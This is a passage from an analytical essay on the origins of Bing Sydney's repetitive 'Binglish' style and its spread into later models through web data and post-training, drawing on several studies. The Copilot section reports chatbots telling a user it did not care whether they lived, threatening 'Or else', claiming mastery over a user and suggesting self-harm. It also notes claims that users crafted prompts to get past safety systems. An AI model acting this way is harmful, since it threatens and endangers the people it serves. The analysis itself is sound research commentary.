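The only direct conflict is between the claim that Microsoft skipped RLHF and the claims that it used RLHF in an unusual way or to excess. These can be partly reconciled, because a model can learn by imitating the outputs of other models, as text-davinci-002 did. Sydney could therefore have picked up habits that RLHF had created in other models without going through RLHF itself.

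The prompt, the length of the conversation and the sampling settings all affect a model after training, so they are compatible with either history. These factors and training could also have reinforced one another. The prompt may have supplied the first run of similar sentences, training may have made the model more likely to continue it, and a low temperature would have made the model less likely to stop. In the earlier example of a repetition trap, the chance of a run of five matching sentences was 43%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 64% if the only alternative at each step is to start the sentence differently.

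The emojis may still need a separate explanation, such as the chat data that Gwern suspected. To tell the other causes apart, researchers would have to ask the original model the same questions with and without its prompt, at several temperatures, and in short and long chats. Milička and Bednářová note that the versions Microsoft used are no longer available, and that OpenAI probably never offered them to outside developers.

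## The style in later models and what it says about training

Within weeks, Microsoft changed Bing Chat so that users could no longer easily bring out the Sydney persona, but the transcripts stayed online, where AI developers collect text to train new models. In February 2023 Gwern predicted that those models would learn the persona from the transcripts, and that each article, tweet and screenshot would help to create an "easily-located 'Sydney' concept". Bing Chat itself could pick up the persona sooner, because it could search the web before answering. When someone asked about Sydney, the search could add descriptions of Sydney's strangest replies to the model's input. Gwern thought this had begun by 16 February 2023, so later transcripts may partly show Bing Chat imitating what people had written about it.

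### Sydney in Llama 3.1

About a year and a half later, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern wrote that Sydney-like personas were still appearing. People had reported them in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and in Microsoft Copilot, but Gwern considered the samples from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the most striking. Those samples were also the least surprising, because Meta had gathered a great deal of web text, a model of that size can learn a passage from few examples, and no post-training had hidden the persona.

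The essay is about the persona, though, and includes no samples of its prose. A model could learn from news articles that Sydney was jealous and threatening without training on enough of Sydney's own text to copy its sentences. Gwern noted that many of the original chats survive only as screenshots, which Llama 3.1 could not process, and expected the persona to be stronger in Llama 4, which would train on images too.

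Gwern expected that commercial models had also learned the persona but would rarely show it. A LessWrong commenter made a related point using a toy model with one "good" and one "bad" persona. In it, extra text about the bad persona might raise its odds by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, while post-training shifts the odds much further toward the good one. On this view, an assistant could have learned Binglish well and never use it until a user asked for Sydney.

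### Copilot and the emojis

By February 2024 Microsoft had renamed Bing Chat as Copilot. A Reddit user asked it not to use emojis, saying that they would cause seizures and that three could be fatal. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot used one, apologised, and did it three more times. It then wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died.

The rest of the reply closely resembles Binglish. Its short paragraphs each end in an emoji, and most contain five sentences with the same opening. The sentences within a paragraph vary less as the reply goes on. One paragraph completes "You should be" with whole clauses, the next adds a single noun to "You are my", and another changes only the verb in "Do you like me?" The reply then repeats "Say yes" five times, "Or else" five times and a ghost emoji five times. This looks more like a repetition trap than most of Sydney's prose does,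 although the chatbot still moved on from each pattern after five repetitions.

One explanation is that the model continued in the character its own emojis implied. The text already contained a plea to avoid emojis and a reply that used one, and someone who replies that way might be careless or cruel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless writer would put an emoji in 20% of paragraphs after such a plea and a cruel writer in 90%, and that the odds of cruelty start at 1 to 99. Each paragraph with an emoji multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The probability of cruelty is then about 4% after one such paragraph, 48% after three and 81% after four. In the Reddit transcript, the first three emojis accompany apologies and the fourth follows "Just kidding".

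The best evidence for this explanation comes from a reporter who tried versions of the prompt at least 20 times. According to Digital Trends' *‘Take this as a threat’*, Copilot sometimes slipped an emoji in at the end of its first paragraph, and the rest of the reply then got steadily worse each time. When it used no emoji, it ended the conversation. It handled bans on commas and other punctuation well. When the reporter mentioned only "great distress", Copilot still used emojis but kept apologising, which also fits the explanation because using an emoji suggests less cruelty when it does less harm.

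These attempts were not a controlled experiment. The emoji and the hostility appeared in the same reply, so something else, such as a turn towards a playful persona, could have caused both. The reporter also suspected that serious subjects such as trauma made the replies darker. Adding an emoji by hand to an otherwise identical first paragraph would have shown whether the emoji itself made a difference.

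Another prompt from that month produced hostility without banning emojis. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a user who complained of being legally required to worship Copilot under the name SupremacyAGI. A typical reply included "I am your superior and your master." The user had supplied the character directly. Copilot seems to have readily taken on hostile roles once the conversation suggested them, and its own emojis were probably only one way that happened.

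A third conversation resembles Sydney's dialogue with Venom. The data scientist Colin Fraser asked Copilot to avoid emojis, but it used them in all six replies. In Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm*, one paragraph of reassurance repeats "I think you are" and ends in 😊. The next paragraph reverses these claims with "Maybe you are not" and ends in 😈, which had marked Venom's lines a year earlier. Microsoft said people had crafted such prompts to get past its safety systems, but Fraser denied trying to manipulate the chatbot.

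Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo by then, so the style had persisted beyond the early GPT-4 behind Sydney. That does not show the newer model learned the style from the web, because Microsoft may have reused its old training dialogues or parts of its prompt. The reporter was also using Creative mode, which was informal and used many emojis anyway.

### The AI Sydney corpus

A better test of learning from the web would use models that other companies had trained. Milička and Bednářová included several in AI Sydney, the collection of stories they published in February 2026. They asked each model for "a very long fairy tale" about two animals that would serve as a hidden metaphor. Each model wrote under three conditions:

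- **Default persona:** no system prompt.
- **Classic Sydney:** the original Bing prompt, as leaked in 2023.
- **Memetic Sydney:** a system prompt consisting only of "You are Sydney".

The metaphor was about one of six topics: anything important for the child, the model's own situation, human–AI coexistence, AI–human coexistence, the ideal relationship between two AIs, or the ideal relationship between two humans. Seven animals, including octopus and hedgehog, gave 21 pairs. With 12 models, the design called for 12 × 3 × 6 × 21 = 4,536 texts, or about 6 million words.

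The paper names only 11 of the 12 models. Five are from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet). The others are DeepSeek-v3, Llama 3.1 405B and a Gemini model listed as 2.5 Pro but with the identifier for 1.5 Pro. The Llama model is the post-trained Instruct version, so the corpus cannot confirm Gwern's report about the base model.

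With the original Bing prompt, Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 requests and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected that it was Claude, then wrote the fables anyway. The three-word prompt is more informative about the style because it gives the model no sentence pattern to copy. If the name "Sydney" brings out Binglish, the model must have learned the connection in training.

Milička and Bednářová report finding Binglish's parallelism in Memetic Sydney's texts, and give an example from Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fable about a turtle and a hedgehog. One character could admit "I'm confused. I'm afraid." and the other "I'm overwhelmed. I'm scattered. I'm insecure." Both confessions continue with sentences containing "I need", and after each the narrator adds a remark that begins "Things" and explains why the character might hide what it has just admitted. The passage repeats itself within each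 speech and across the two, much as the November 2022 log did.

The example is a good match, but it is the only one in the paper, which doesn't count how often such passages occur. Fairy tales are also full of repetition, and a story about two friends is likely to include matching speeches. Most importantly, Milička and Bednářová do not compare the amount of repetition with that in the default persona's fables. If Claude 4.5 Sonnet writes such passages just as often without a system prompt, they come from the model or the genre rather than from Sydney. The corpus is public and grammatically annotated, so anyone could check this by counting neighbouring sentences that open with the same words. Including the fables written with the original prompt would also help show whether that prompt's repetitive format affects the prose.

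If the comparison did favour Memetic Sydney, it would show that a model can learn the style from text and produce it without the original sampling settings, since Milička and Bednářová used a temperature of 1. It would not show why the first Sydney wrote that way, because a low temperature could have created the style in 2022 and 2023, and later models could have copied it from the transcripts. The transcripts also make it harder to test the original causes with recent models, because a model that writes Binglish under the Bing prompt may be responding to the prompt or copying Sydney transcripts from its training data.

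### From repeated frames to "not X, but Y"

ChatGPT's style has spread in a similar way. Gwern notes that even models without RLHF now imitate it, because the web and many training sets contain so much of ChatGPT's output. The best-known habit of recent assistants is to deny one thing and assert another, as in "it's not X; it's Y". *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each of several models with human writing, and found this pattern up to 6.3 times as often in the models. Gemma-3-12b, a Google model, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. Related models shared habits, which differed between model families.

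Recent assistants' "it's not X; it's Y" is a fixed template with gaps to fill, like the sentence patterns in Binglish. Sydney used a pattern several times in a row and then dropped it, so a reader could notice the repetition in a single paragraph. A recent assistant may use its template once in each of several consecutive answers, so it looks unremarkable in any one of them.

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin version, "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. Of the 307 model uses the researchers classified, only four were wrong, but 52.8% were unnecessary, usually because nobody had suggested X or because the answer had already dealt with it. Of the human uses, 33.3% were unnecessary, but that sample contained just 33.

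A rater who sees one answer at a time has little reason to object to such a sentence. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is how "rather than" became so common. The phrase appeared seven times as often in language technology papers in 2026 as in 2019. Two of the researchers, who did not know where each example came from, found only about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying. But a typical paper has several, and the team estimated that about half of the papers had at least one that would annoy a given reader. Comparisons of single answers give little weight to this cumulative effect.

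The same reasoning suggests that RLHF should be better at removing Binglish than at removing "not X, but Y", because anyone rating an answer can see that five sentences in a row begin with "I do not". It does not suggest that RLHF should remove emojis, and Zamaraeva and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters and reward models favoured them.

### The same models before and after post-training

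Some developers publish copies of a model from each stage of training, which lets researchers measure these effects directly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares the base model of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with two versions, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages of training on different data. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The third was reinforcement learning (RL) that mainly rewarded answers a program could check, so it was not RLHF.

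The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. This table gives the changes at each stage as percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| RL | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range. Instruct also started from the fine-tuned Think model, so it had regained some lost variety by the end of its own supervised fine-tuning. The large drop in variety at the first stage shows that imitation alone can make a model's answers much more alike.

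On story prompts, Think's score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which compares studies of variety in model output, lists two with similarly mixed results. In one, by Guo and colleagues, instruction tuning increased variety of vocabulary but reduced variety of sentence structure and meaning. In the other, post-training made separate answers more alike, though each answer covered more points of view.

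The wording score counts distinct sequences of words, so Think's score may have risen partly because the loops in the base model's stories disappeared. RL lowered the score on nearly all tasks, so the rise probably came from SFT or DPO. If it came from SFT, then good examples can remove much of a base model's repetition without any ratings, contrary to Gwern's explanation of Binglish. But the score does not separate repetition within a story from overlap between stories, and Think learned from about 2.3 million examples, while Microsoft may have had far fewer, or worse ones.

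Peng and colleagues found more direct evidence that post-training adds habits. They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 versions of open models from five families. "Not X, but Y" became more frequent between the base model and supervised fine-tuning in all five families, and rose again after direct preference optimization (DPO) in the two families where they could test it. In the DPO data, the preferred answers were more likely than the rejected ones to contain the pattern, by 14.7% in one family and 26.5% in the other. Three of five reward models usually scored "not X, but Y" higher than "Y, not X", even where the correction was unnecessary.

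These are correlations, since nobody retrained the models without the pattern, and the increases were small. Ten of the 12 versions still used it less than people did. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three training stages of one of the same models, Tülu 3 8B, write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, and found no consistent increase in "rather than". For abstracts from 2026, the phrase's rate per 1,000 words was 0.44 after SFT, 0.22 after DPO and 0.21 after RL. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol reached 2.24 on a larger set of 2026 abstracts. Ordinary post-training can evidently leave a habit rare, so the high rates in commercial models probably depend on unpublished data or rewards.

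Developers can also train a habit away on purpose. Paech and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12b lists of 2,000 to 8,000 overused patterns and trained it to choose other words where these began. The patterns became 83–92% rarer, and writing quality stayed within 1% of the original. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removed slightly fewer patterns and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points on a 100-point scale.

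A model may still express the same contrast in other words. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that when GPT-6-sol revised its papers based on 2026 abstracts, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. But the model seldom swapped one for the other in the same sentence, so most of the new contrasts were additions elsewhere in the text.
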